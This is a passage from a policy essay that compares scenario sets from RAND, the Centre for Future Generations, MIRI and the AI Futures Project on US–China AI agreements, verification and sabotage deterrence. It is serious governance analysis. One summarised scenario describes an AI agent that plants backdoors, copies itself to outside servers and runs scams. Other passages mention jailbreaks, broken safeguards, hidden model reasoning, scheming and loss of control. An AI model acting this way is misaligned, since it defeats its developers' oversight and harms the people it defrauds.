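Pavel and colleagues start with the coalition of democracies because it reflects "what many policymakers and technologists hope will come to pass". Chinese developers also build AGI in this scenario, but the allies' restrictions on chips and other inputs keep China from using it fully. Pavel and colleagues call the outcome positive from an American point of view. The scenario counts as "optimistic" even though only allies cooperate in it.

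Restricting China's access to chips helps produce both the good outcome in the coalition scenario and the crisis in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". The set partly explains the difference. In the coalition scenario, AGI favours neither attack nor defence, so the military balance does not change rapidly. In the crisis scenario, China's leaders see the American lead as a military threat. But a planner in Washington would have to choose a chip policy before knowing which outcome it would lead to. Neither scenario includes an agreement that might make China less afraid of the result.

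RAND describes the two halts as "inexhaustive counterfactuals" that show how governments might stop the technology. "Counterfactual" is an odd word for something that could still happen, and it sets the halts apart from the other six scenarios, but it doesn't mean they are implausible. RAND wants to give policymakers "specific, plausible future vignettes" and does not exclude the halts from that aim. "Exploitable" clearly fits "The Corked Bottle", however, because a prisoner's dilemma rewards whoever cheats.

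The report's conclusion is more favourable to cooperation than its scenarios are. Pavel and colleagues write that successful governance depends on trust between major powers, a shared view of the threat and institutions that can monitor compliance. They give the coalition of democracies as an example, but the trust in that scenario is among allies, and nobody monitors a treaty. "The Corked Bottle" is the scenario with international monitoring, and the monitoring works badly. They also warn that tensions rise when cooperation fails, but no scenario shows what happens when the United States and China cooperate successfully.

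RAND makes a modest proposal for rivals to talk, as a response to its "Cold War 2" scenario rather than as a separate scenario. It suggests that greater openness about AGI development could reduce misunderstandings between the great powers. It also recommends Track Two diplomacy, which means meetings between experts and organisations outside government. RAND says that such contacts have eased tensions in past rivalries, and that similar exchanges on AGI could build trust and identify areas for limited cooperation.

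Other RAND researchers went further a month later. *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that such cooperation is both possible and essential, though it will need deliberate diplomacy. It proposes building on a November 2024 agreement in which the two countries' leaders said that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. That was a small but real commitment between rivals, and a scenario about wider restraint could have started from it.

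### Earlier versions in which governance succeeds

"The Corked Bottle" was originally classed as a success. The script for the 26 interviews, reprinted in an appendix, sorts possible futures under the headings "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses", and "The Corked Bottle" is one of the two wins. In its one-line description, AGI development stops because the risks seem too great. In the other win, "New Renaissance", humans keep AGI in check and its development continues under controls, leading to a period of rapid scientific discovery. In the three losses, AI takes over, one country or alliance dominates, or groups outside government use AGI to create anarchy.

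Interviewers asked which future was most likely and which was preferable, but Pavel and colleagues do not report how many people chose each one. In the published set, "New Renaissance" no longer appears, at least under that name, and "The Corked Bottle" has become a scenario in which both powers evade a treaty. They say they developed the final scenarios from the interviews and a literature review, but they do not explain these two changes.

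The interviews suggest a reason for the distrust in the story. Experts doubted that international governance was feasible, mainly because national interests conflict in complicated ways and the technology moves quickly. They thought a cooperative approach would probably fail if the United States and China did not trust each other.

But some interviewees favoured cooperation through a "CERN for AI", a multilateral body that would centralise AGI development. The name refers to the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Others preferred the United States to keep a permanent lead with a group of trusted partners. The final set of futures includes several versions of American leadership but no joint laboratory.

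An earlier RAND set came closer to that idea. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, described four futures that differed in who controlled AI development. American companies led in one, the American government in another and Chinese organisations in a third. In the fourth, "Great Power Public-Private Consortium", many governments funded a partnership with companies, universities and civil society. The partners developed joint methods for testing whether AI systems were reliable, international bodies set standards for responsible use, and the result was economic growth and AI systems that were safe and fair.

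The consortium may not have involved cooperation between rivals. The scenario doesn't specify whether China belonged, and the photograph beside it shows a summit of the G7, of which China is not a member. It also omits how members settled disputes and what happened if one of them cheated. Four of its authors later worked on the 2025 set, where the nearest equivalent, the coalition of democracies, is described in more detail but is much narrower.

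### The case for writing a treaty that fails

The 2023 consortium scenario is more hopeful, but everyone in it behaves well, so officials have nothing to decide. In "The Corked Bottle," they would face difficult decisions about whether a burst of Chinese scientific discoveries was evidence of a covert project, and how much of their own intelligence to reveal when accusing China of cheating.

The governments' motives are also believable. An accident might frighten both into signing a treaty, but it would not end their rivalry or make AGI less useful. Each would still worry that the other might develop it in secret, and would see a secret programme of its own as protection. Keeping the commitment for years would be harder than making it in the weeks after a disaster, especially if nobody could properly check compliance.

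RAND, an American institute, has also written a scenario in which the United States cheats. That should prompt American readers, who might otherwise think of compliance as only China's problem, to ask what inspections their own government would accept at its military sites and at its AI contractors.

"The Corked Bottle" also provides a hard test of the treaty's value, because both sides evade it. A treaty that helps only when everyone obeys it requires trust that the United States and China do not have. This treaty does some good without that trust, so supporters of an agreement could use the scenario to argue that they are not relying on good faith.

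These are good reasons to include an evaded treaty in a scenario set, but they do not show that arms control normally leads to evasion. Only the paper's historical comparisons could support that claim.

### The record of the nuclear treaties

Pavel and colleagues compare the restrictions and monitoring in "The Corked Bottle" to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear activities. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

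Several members have cheated. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme, which came to light after the Gulf War in 1991. Libya admitted to a covert programme in 2003. North Korea announced its withdrawal that year and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq's case is particularly close to the problem in "The Corked Bottle", because inspections of declared data centres could miss an undeclared one.

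The treaty nevertheless coincided with much less proliferation than many people had feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries are known or believed to have them, and three of those, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty. American alliances and pressure were part of the reason. After the discovery in Iraq, governments agreed on stronger inspection powers that countries could accept voluntarily. Officials in "The Corked Bottle" could try to repair their treaty in a similar way.

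The comparison with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty works well for the part of the scenario in which the United States and China keep AGI from others, but badly for the part in which they evade limits on themselves. The treaty put no cap on the American or Soviet arsenals, so the superpowers could keep building weapons openly, whereas a covert AGI project would breach an agreed limit.

The other comparison is with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It is closer to an AI treaty between rivals because both sides accepted the same limits, agreeing to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each country had visited the other's bases and monitored one of its missile plants.

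Pavel and colleagues stress that both countries kept developing weapons while they made treaties, so as not to fall behind. They did, but the 1987 treaty did not ban missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so developing those was not cheating. The serious accusation came in 2014, when the United States said publicly that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of its own violations, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

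Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and American intelligence officials later said that Russia had probably begun to develop the missile by the middle of that decade. The timing fits the idea that inspections discourage cheating, though relations between the two countries had also worsened for other reasons. By then, the treaty had removed an entire class of missiles. Missiles are easier to count than AI models, which people can copy as files, so the treaty's record may be too encouraging for AI. Large data centres are more like missile plants because inspectors can find them and stand at the gate.

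The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the paper does not mention, better supports its scenario of a treaty that both sides evade. The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued. But the United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so even in this case only one superpower ran a large secret programme in breach of the ban.

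These cases support the view that some governments will cheat, particularly when inspections are weak, but they give less support to a story in which both leading powers cheat from the beginning. In a version of "The Corked Bottle" closer to this history, one power would comply while the other ran a covert project. The complying government would have to decide whether to publish its evidence of cheating, demand wider inspections, or leave the treaty and restart its own programme. It could also complain freely, whereas in RAND's version each government worries that an accusation would lead inspectors to its own secret data centres.

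## Sets that give cooperation a future of its own

In RAND's treaty scenario, both signatories cheat. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario, a US–China agreement instead fails when the American president announces an exception, Beijing copies it within days, and the race resumes. Inspectors might detect cheating, but they can do little about an exception that both governments have made in public.

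The fullest accounts of rivals living under an AI agreement come mainly from authors outside defence institutions. The Centre for Future Generations, in Brussels, writes for policymakers and worries about what concentrated AI power would do to other countries' sovereignty, especially in the EU. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has long warned that ASI could cause human extinction. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, sets out a research agenda and calls on the US national-security community in particular to act on it, which makes it a borderline defence-oriented set. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about a rapid and badly controlled AI takeoff. Its new scenario, *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, came out in July 2026 and describes what the group thinks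 governments should do.

### A deal on what each side can see

The pivotal event in the "Diplomacy" scenario by Özcan and colleagues is a fairly small accident. In September 2027 a fictional American company, FrontierAI, releases an AI agent called Nova. Months earlier, while helping engineers improve the company's cybersecurity, Nova had planted backdoors in its internal systems. When a user presses Nova to make quick money from cryptocurrency, it finds one of these backdoors, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts running scams. Nova has made about $140,000 by the time FrontierAI and US Cyber Command shut it down.

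Nobody dies, but the public can understand the incident, unlike the research papers that had warned of such behaviour. The American president calls on companies to pause new deployments. A summit in Washington in early 2028 pools money for alignment research, and the American and Chinese presidents get a hotline for AI emergencies. Work on more capable systems then resumes in both countries. Plans for a UN monitoring agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), stay vague.

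In February 2029 EthosAI, the most cautious American developer, announces that it cannot make its newest model safe to release. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The company asks both governments to ban models above a certain capability. It wants the ban to cover models that developers use only internally, because people could lose control of an AI during training.

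The two presidents use the hotline to agree on a narrower deal. Both countries will stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public. They will also ban open models, which anyone can download and alter, if training them took more than 10²⁷ operations. By the Centre's figures, that is about 100 times the scale of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Neither country limits internal development. Each government can see what the other's companies release but not what they train, so the deal covers releases, which both sides can check, but not the danger of losing control during training.

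The American–Soviet agreement of 1972 on long-range missiles was a similar compromise. It limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then added warheads. "Diplomacy" does not draw this parallel, but its two endings explore the same problem of what rivals do with the part of the competition that an agreement leaves open.

### Two endings for the same deal

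In "Licensed utopia", researchers announce in October 2029 that they can detect with high accuracy whether an AI is being deceptive. Six months later they have a general method for preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers. Governments negotiate a treaty only after these advances, and the negotiations take a year.

The treaty lets companies develop models up to a capability threshold, which members review each year and can raise by supermajority vote. Licensed companies accept audits and on-site inspections. They also pay a fee and a 25% tax on AI, and the money goes to member countries according to population and development needs. The IAEA enforces the rules because there is too little time to set up a new agency.

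These arrangements give countries without large AI companies a reason to support the treaty. They also create problems a planner could work on. A handful of licensed firms become very powerful. A country excluded from the treaty tries to steal a model and blackmails two researchers into revealing important ideas, so the members suspend new licences while they tighten security. The EU then proposes keeping the models in secure public facilities, and the companies object that this would stifle innovation.

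But no member breaks the treaty in the year or so the story covers, and researchers solve the worst technical problem before anyone signs. The ending is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States and China would hold back while they still feared AI and each other.

Both fears persist in "Unstable pause." The newest models no longer reason in ordinary language, so researchers cannot follow their reasoning by reading it. The deal makes this problem worse because it bars companies from releasing those models. Universities and safety institutes outside the United States cannot study them, and the systems they can study may be too simple to hide deception. Some experts suggest sharing the newest models with a few trusted scientists, but both governments hesitate, the Americans because this could reveal military capabilities. The limit was meant to give safety research more time, but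 it has deprived many safety researchers of the systems they need to study. Someone who recommended a ban on releases in one line of a chart would probably miss this effect.

Diplomats discuss extending the deal to internal development. Special chips could record training and block unauthorised runs, but a government might remove the safeguards or secretly make chips without them. Inspectors stationed at the other country's chip plants might take bribes. Meanwhile, military programmes advance, and some American officials come to believe that better AI could decide a war over Taiwan within two years.

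In July 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive asks a new American president to reconsider the pause. The president approves a 12-month "controlled pilot", in which the company's AI research agents work on government-approved projects inside classified data centres. China announces the same within days. Both governments describe the pilots as confidence-building measures, but their generals treat them as a race for scientific advantage.

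In "Licensed utopia", too, both countries partly lift their restrictions and let companies run stronger models in their most secure data centres, which defence departments also use to prepare for cyberwar. This does little harm there because alignment research succeeds soon afterwards. In the Centre's two endings, whether cooperation lasts therefore depends far more on science than on diplomacy. That may be right, but it would be useful to have a third ending in which the science stays difficult and the two governments keep their restrictions anyway. It would show what they had to offer each other each year to make waiting tolerable.

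### A truce that nobody can verify

By contrast, one baseline assumption of the Centre's "Arms race" scenario is that no country can reliably prove who is training advanced AI, or where, so arms control breaks down. By mid-2028 the United States and China both have secret state projects. China has stolen American models but is falling behind again, and its president fears that ASI will give the United States an unassailable military advantage.

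In July he proposes that both countries pause military AI development and links the offer to what China does in the Taiwan Strait. Britain and India try to arrange negotiations. The United States refuses because it could not reliably check that China was complying.

The refusal follows directly from the scenario's assumption about verification, so it is not evidence of how an American government would respond. The events after the refusal are more informative. In "Hot war", China invades Taiwan a month later, and largely automated command systems launch retaliatory strikes within seconds. In "Multipolar world", China blockades the island and threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the United States halts its secret AI work. The American president then accepts a truce that neither side can verify, although his government had recently rejected an agreement because it could not be verified.

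The terms go well beyond AI. The United States pauses selected military programmes on condition that China does too, imposes no further export restrictions on AI hardware and promises not to target Chinese infrastructure. China lifts important tariffs and guarantees access to the minerals that chip and battery makers need. The monitoring comes only later, when the EU and several neutral countries offer to mediate.

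Monitors then run into a problem the negotiators had not foreseen. Developers have learned to improve a model with a small amount of carefully chosen data, which they find by running the model extensively, and from outside this looks the same as serving ordinary customers. Governments respond by severely restricting commercial AI, and markets crash further. Each time one side accuses the other of a violation, both stop short of war because they cannot confirm the evidence, and they reluctantly give the monitors more authority. The EU eventually argues that it cannot monitor systems it does not understand and wins permission to develop its own advanced AI, which the United States and China then have to arrange to monitor.

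In this sequence, the truce comes first and creates the demand for inspectors, which undercuts the premise that arms control must wait for verification. Nobody should choose to reach an agreement through a nuclear crisis, but an American planner could ask whether Washington should have replied to the Chinese offer in July 2028 by proposing inspections.

Rivals also coordinate in "Decentralised mayhem", a scenario about slow progress. A research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model, and hackers use the altered versions in a wave of cyberattacks. The United States, the EU and China hurriedly pass matching laws that ban publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This modest example of shared safety standards leads to nothing larger, because the next global summit attracts mostly Western countries. The scenario suggests that governments might find it easier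 to agree on keeping AI from criminals than on limiting themselves, much as the signatories do in RAND's "The Corked Bottle".

### MIRI's off switch

Barnett and Scher describe four situations without plots, dates or characters, and they follow each description with a list of research questions.

| Scenario | What governments do | MIRI's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | They build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and later use them. | The preferred course |
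| US National Project | Washington races to build advanced AI and gain control over AI development everywhere. | Unacceptable: the builders could lose control of the AI, rivals could go to war to stop them, or a faction could seize power. |
| Light-Touch | They regulate little, much as they do now, while companies compete. | Unacceptable: companies could lose control of their systems, and dangerous AI could reach terrorists and hostile states. |
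| Threat of Sabotage | Each power slows down because its rivals could wreck its AI projects. | Unacceptable: the standoff is unstable and could end in war or a renewed race. |

The off switch is a set of technical, legal and institutional tools. Governments would need to know where advanced AI chips are and be able to check how their owners use them. They would also need the legal power to stop dangerous work and an international body or procedure for deciding when to do so. The halt is the decision to use these tools against all frontier AI development. It would last until researchers could justify confidence that progress was safe, which might take decades.

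Separating the two steps is politically useful as well as sound planning. A government that sees no need for a halt today might still want to be able to impose one in an emergency, so the United States and China could begin work on the switch while they disagreed about the danger. However, each might suspect the other of planning to time a demand for a halt to its own advantage.

MIRI rejects the other three scenarios largely because it believes developers would probably lose control of an ASI built with anything like current methods. If so, an American lead offers no protection, because an uncontrolled American ASI would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. Someone who thinks developers can solve the control problem in time could reasonably prefer the US National Project. RAND's "The New '90s" is a similar scenario, in which Washington takes over AGI development and gains a lead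 of years. RAND disagrees with MIRI about the AI this policy would produce, and lists the scenario among the futures that strengthen the United States.

The MIRI scenario has no plot, so it gives officials less to rehearse than either ending of "Diplomacy", but it better shows what someone would need to build beforehand. MIRI researchers later drafted a treaty, and in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) they concede that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI and imposing costs on industry.

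### Deterrence by sabotage

MIRI's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

The argument begins with a country that is close to building ASI. If it succeeds, it may be able to dominate its rivals, and if it loses control of the system, the rivals may suffer along with everyone else. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The country knows this and decides not to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already more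 or less in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

This kind of restraint doesn't require trust or inspectors, but each power must be able to detect a dangerous project in time to damage it, and both must have roughly the same idea of what would provoke an attack. If China regards a new American training run as a bid for dominance and the United States regards it as routine, deterrence has already failed. Rivals can reduce that danger by explaining their limits to each other. The three authors recommend making clear how a conflict would escalate and being more transparent about AI projects, and they discuss AI-assisted inspections. Each of these steps makes the arrangement more like the agreement it was supposed to replace.

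In the "Arms race" scenario by Özcan and colleagues, an American cyberattack in February 2028 disables much of the power supply to China's main AI project but delays it by only a month. China retaliates against power grids near American data centres, but backup generators limit the damage. The Chinese president becomes more desperate and, five months later, offers the pause that Washington rejects. This is fiction, and neither country had issued a clear threat beforehand, so it does not refute the theory. But it does raise the question of how much damage sabotage must do to restrain a rival rather than provoke one.

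### Plan A: who agrees to what

Plan A includes the threat of sabotage in a formal agreement. It is closer to one long scenario with branches where things go wrong than to a set of contrasting futures. The *AI 2040: Plan A* thread on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo. In their launch statement, they describe the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, though one they find "plausible enough to aim for". In their account, the American and Chinese governments delay ASI from 2030 to 2040.

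Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, explains its main rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves realistically and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI systems convinces the government that it is losing control of events. It cannot slow down alone without letting China catch up, so the president proposes joint regulation.

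China accepts because it has similar fears about the speed of change, and because it is behind and prefers an enforced tie to a race it expects to lose. The second motive is believable but makes the plan sensitive to timing, since China would have less to gain from a tie if it caught up, as it briefly does in the "Arms race" scenario.

The order of events matters a good deal. Putting Alexander's account together with a shorter outline by the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, it goes roughly like this:

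1. Each country declares its AI chips and data centres. Investigators trace other chips through the sales records of the companies that made them.
2. The whole world stops training new models but can go on using existing ones.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the authors call Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies have to reveal their algorithms and give others access to their models. They do not publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a covert project could use them.
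4. AI chips go into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Inspectors in chip factories check that new chips go there too.
5. In the early 2030s developers train stronger systems under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together.
6. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the most gifted humans, and use enormous numbers of them to work on alignment.
7. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems are aligned, governments give AI the final say over their most dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons.

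*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes an agreement in which each country regulates its own companies and the others can verify what those companies are doing. There is no world regulator. The agreement begins with two countries and eventually covers every country that has a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Other countries get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules.

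### What holds Plan A together

The agreement is meant to be worthwhile even for a government that expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. Investigators could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave few for a covert project.

Under the next mechanism, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, the two powers put their new data centres in countries where the rival could easily seize them, with China building in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the agreement collapses, American and Canadian forces will move on the Chinese data centres, and China will destroy its own machines to keep them out of American hands. The same applies in reverse. Rivals might also hold switches that disable each other's data centres. If the deal collapsed, both sides would then lose their most powerful computers, and neither would have a head start.

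The logic is ingenious, but both governments would have to agree to put some of their most valuable property within a rival's reach and keep it there during a crisis. China would also have to believe that its staff in Canada would have enough warning to act. If the destruction failed, all the new data centres would make the next race faster. Larsen acknowledges this danger, according to hardlyworking1. He thinks building the data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious concern, verification is reliable and the destruction mechanism works.

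The plan also assumes that the agreement will not last. Alexander notes that the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, until the last of them expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was in full effect for barely two years. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms will keep improving until training a dangerous system no longer requires a huge data centre and inspectors cannot find everyone who might be doing it. The plan therefore calls for solving alignment within a decade or two, while the agreement still works.

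This is the main disagreement between Plan A and MIRI's halt. The AI Futures Project calls a complete stop Plan S and has considerable sympathy for it, but thinks even a good version could plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another dangerous race. It considers Plan S better if the agreement is stable and stronger AI would do little to help safety research, and Plan A better if the agreement is fragile and stronger AI would help a lot. So people who agree that the United States and China should pause can still disagree about what to do during the pause, and a recommendation that says only "international cooperation" hides that disagreement.

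The plan largely lacks decision procedures, which is why *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post, calls it only half of a deal. According to a passage that hardlyworking1 quotes from the plan, if one country dislikes another's research, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". That is a start, but it doesn't settle what happens if American researchers consider it safe to raise the capability ceiling and Chinese researchers do not. The treaty in "Licensed utopia" at least specifies a rule for such disputes, a supermajority vote, though it is hard to picture either Washington or Beijing accepting defeat in one.

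A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the plan would give the American and Chinese governments constant oversight of all computing, which he found at least as frightening as ASI. The authors address a different worry, economic sacrifice, by predicting spectacular growth under the agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized their advice as slowing everything down, but by Alexander's account the two countries go as fast as they safely can, and the economy sometimes more than doubles in a year.

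Such growth would threaten the agreement. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a quarter each year and be about nine times as large after ten years. The countries in Plan A therefore agree to confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor, which extends the agreement from data centres to factories.

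### Why write the agreement out?

That last step shows how a story can reveal a problem that a recommendation cannot. Someone can advise governments to limit AI jointly without saying what happens when one economy outgrows the other, but someone describing the year 2035 has to say. Storytelling also revealed that the release ban in "Unstable pause" deprives safety researchers of what they need, and that the monitors in "Multipolar world" cannot distinguish customer service from weapons research.

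Stories can also show an agreement failing gradually, whereas analysts tend to ask only whether a treaty would hold or collapse. At the end of "Unstable pause", the treaty is still formally in force, and the leaders have persuaded themselves that they are respecting it. An official who has followed that gradual failure has a better chance of recognising an early exception as the start of one. Alexander also argues that large political changes tend to happen in a crisis, when governments reach for a plan that somebody has already worked out.

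The objection is that these stories are advocacy. Their authors want cooperation and can write stories in which it succeeds. The Centre for Future Generations puts the word "utopia" in a title, Barnett and Scher say which of their four scenarios they favour, and Alexander calls Plan A a wish list. A vivid account of a working treaty may leave readers thinking that the authors have shown such a treaty to be possible, when they have only imagined it in detail.

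Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticizes Plan A on the grounds that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken a rule, but cannot give that country a reason to keep accepting the rule after its leaders, technology and relative power have changed. A reader who commented on the launch statement thought that the story seemed to assume American politicians would see AI as safety researchers do by 2028, and that it left out the possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies.

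The AI Futures Project does not claim that the America it depicts is realistic. According to Alexander, it argues that Plan A should serve as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or looser rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A's. This is a fair use for a wish list, though it tests other people's plans rather than Plan A itself. The Centre for Future Generations justifies its scenarios more modestly, saying it chose them both for their plausibility and as thought-provoking starting points for planning. It also gave "Diplomacy" a bad ending, which advocates of a treaty might have preferred to leave out.

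The bias matters more for some users of the story than for others. Every American decision in Plan A is correct, so an American official cannot use it to test American policy. A Canadian official, however, could take those decisions as given and ask what Ottawa should demand in return for hosting Chinese data centres that the United States might one day seize.

Americans would learn more from "Unstable pause", in which nobody is unusually wise. An exercise could begin in July 2031, just after FrontierAI's chief executive has left the Oval Office. The players would decide whether a year of faster research is worth the announcement that Beijing will make a few days later.

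## Whether the choice of axes keeps cooperation out

A scenario set can include cooperation even when neither of its axes is about cooperation. The published axes of the Centre for Future Generations' set are the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development, yet its "Diplomacy" scenario includes a US–China agreement.

The choice of axes only partly explains why defence-oriented sets contain so few cooperative branches. Some kinds of agreement disappear because they don't fit into a grid. But RAND and the Ottawa team both had a combination available in which rivals hold back together, and both left it out later, when they chose which scenarios to write.

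### Three agreements in RAND's grid

Pavel and colleagues sort AGI futures by how centralised AGI development is and by whose power grows as a result. One way to test whether this grid excludes cooperation is to invent some agreements and check whether each fits in a cell.

Suppose first that the United States and China ban AGI development, let inspectors into each other's data centres, and are still keeping the ban ten years later. This scenario belongs in the column for halted development, and fits there better than "The Corked Bottle" does, because development continues in "The Corked Bottle". The row is harder to choose because several actors "tightly race" to develop AGI in one and a single actor leads in the other, while countries that obey a ban do neither. The scenario would have to go in the racing row because the countries were racing before they signed the treaty.

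The column's definition, which says halted AGI "has no impact on geopolitics", is also misleading, because the treaty itself would have a considerable impact. Chinese inspectors would work in American data centres, chip makers would report their sales to foreigners, and other countries would react to being told what they could not build. A planner who took the definition literally would overlook these effects.

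Still, a treaty that both powers keep would fit in one of the cells. Pavel and colleagues published only one story per cell, and the axes did not force them to fill that cell with a story about a treaty that both powers evade.

A joint project fits the grid less well. Suppose the two governments pool their chips, build AGI in one laboratory and share control of it. The paper's description of centralised development allows for "a single actor or small coalition", so the project can go in the lower row, but choosing a column is harder. Say, for illustration, that the United States starts with 30% of the world's power, China with 20% and everyone else with 50%, and that the project changes these shares to 42%, 28% and 30%. Both partners' shares have grown by two-fifths, and the ratio between them is still three to two.

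Under the first column's definition, AGI has strengthened the United States, because the country is more powerful than it was before AGI. China meets the same test under the second column's definition, although that column's heading requires adversaries to gain *over* the United States. Pavel and colleagues folded this fifth outcome, in which both sides gain, into the two one-sided columns on the grounds that such gains often favour one side. The partners would presumably design a joint project to prevent that imbalance, though the generalisation may be fair for technology in general.

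The project looks like American dominance if it is forced into the first column, beside "The New '90s", and like Chinese dominance if it is forced into the second, beside "Authoritarian Advantage". Both placements hide the main point, that neither government can use the AGI against the other. No column shows the fall in everyone else's share from 50% to 30%, though Canada and the EU would probably consider it the most important number in the example.

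Several people RAND interviewed proposed a partnership between governments and AI developers, which might have to include actors from rival countries, according to the summary of their views. Others thought a smaller partnership of the United States and its allies would benefit the United States more. Only the smaller partnership has a scenario in the final set.

The third case is shared safety standards. Suppose both countries race to build AGI, but developers in each must pass the same safety tests before they deploy a system. This world fits easily into the "Cold War 2" cell, but so would a world where neither country uses the tests, even though a catastrophic accident is more likely without them. The two share a cell because the columns record who gains power, and common tests need not change that.

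In their discussion of "Cold War 2", Pavel and colleagues warn that divergent safety standards increase the danger of catastrophic failures. They compare the problem to biotechnology, where weak coordination has held back universal standards. But the scenario they describe is one without coordination.

In "Cold War 2", the United States keeps rough economic and military parity with China. The scenario appears in the column for adversaries' gains because the United States was ahead before AGI. The columns measure only relative power, which American planners have good reason to track. Arms-control treaties often set equal limits, as the 1987 missile treaty did. An AI treaty with equal limits, signed while the United States was ahead, would therefore count as a Chinese gain, even if it was fair and made Americans safer.

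### Sixty combinations instead of thirty

The Ottawa set's three variables are all about the technology and its builders: five capability paths, two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of frontier developers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota put relations between the AI powers on a separate list of "Other Variables", which they mostly left out of the scenarios or "implicitly assumed".

Every scenario still assumes some value for a variable that is missing from the chart, and these scenarios usually assume rivalry. That assumption matters more than the omission. In the version of "Hypercompetition" with two state-controlled ASIs, the American and Chinese governments compete intensely, but two governments with one ASI each could also have a treaty.

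Counting developers hides joint projects in a similar way. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say the number of developers at the frontier might fall because one pulls far ahead, leaders sabotage their competitors, or a government merges its own country's companies, but they do not list two governments merging their projects. The paper mentions joint control of an ASI in a one-line variant, but on the chart an international organisation would count as a single developer, just like a company under one chief executive. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider this difference important, writing that a state or an international organisation, given adequate checks and balances, is more likely than a company to aim for the general good.

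The authors state their selection rules openly, so it is possible to count what each one removes.

| Rule | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Start with every combination | 30 |
| Drop the path that reaches AGI but not ASI by 2030 | 24 |
| Treat the "plateau" and "fast" paths as one | 18 |
| For the weaker systems ("stall" and "fast"), keep only the controllable versions | 12 |
| Choose or merge the numbers of developers | 5 |

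The reasons for these steps are mostly sensible. Controllable systems spread faster, for example, so they create more opportunities for misuse. The last step merges the three versions of "Rogue ASI" because humans lose whether there is one rogue system or several. Most of the rules have nothing to do with cooperation.

The exception is the merger of "plateau" and "fast", because the authors would treat a plateau differently if it were "imposed and assured by policy". The purpose of verification is to provide that assurance. Two versions of 2030 could have identical AI systems and differ only in what people know about AI progress in 2031. Without verification, an army has to buy equipment that may be obsolete within months of a breakthrough, whereas verification lets both the army and its rival plan for a decade.

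Cass-Beggs and da Mota noticed that difference and could have made the imposed plateau a sixth scenario, but they discuss it in footnotes instead. One footnote sets out two conditions for it, which already outline a scenario. Governments must conclude that AGI and ASI are too dangerous until developers can give assurances about control and security, and they must manage to apply similar restrictions everywhere.

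Their general preference for extreme futures works against such a scenario, since restraint produces weaker AI and fewer spectacular dangers. But they justify this preference by saying that extreme futures are more challenging and more neglected, and a restrained future is both. They say an imposed plateau would be challenging to maintain, and it appears only in the footnotes.

Now suppose the authors had added a yes-or-no variable for verified restraint, meaning that the United States and China have agreed on limits to AI and can check each other's compliance. The 30 combinations would become 60, and half of them would contain an agreement. Here are two of the new ones, both with controllable systems and two frontier developers:

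- *Plateau, with verified restraint:* The leading American and Chinese developers run systems just short of AGI, and neither may begin a large training run until the other country's inspectors have approved it.
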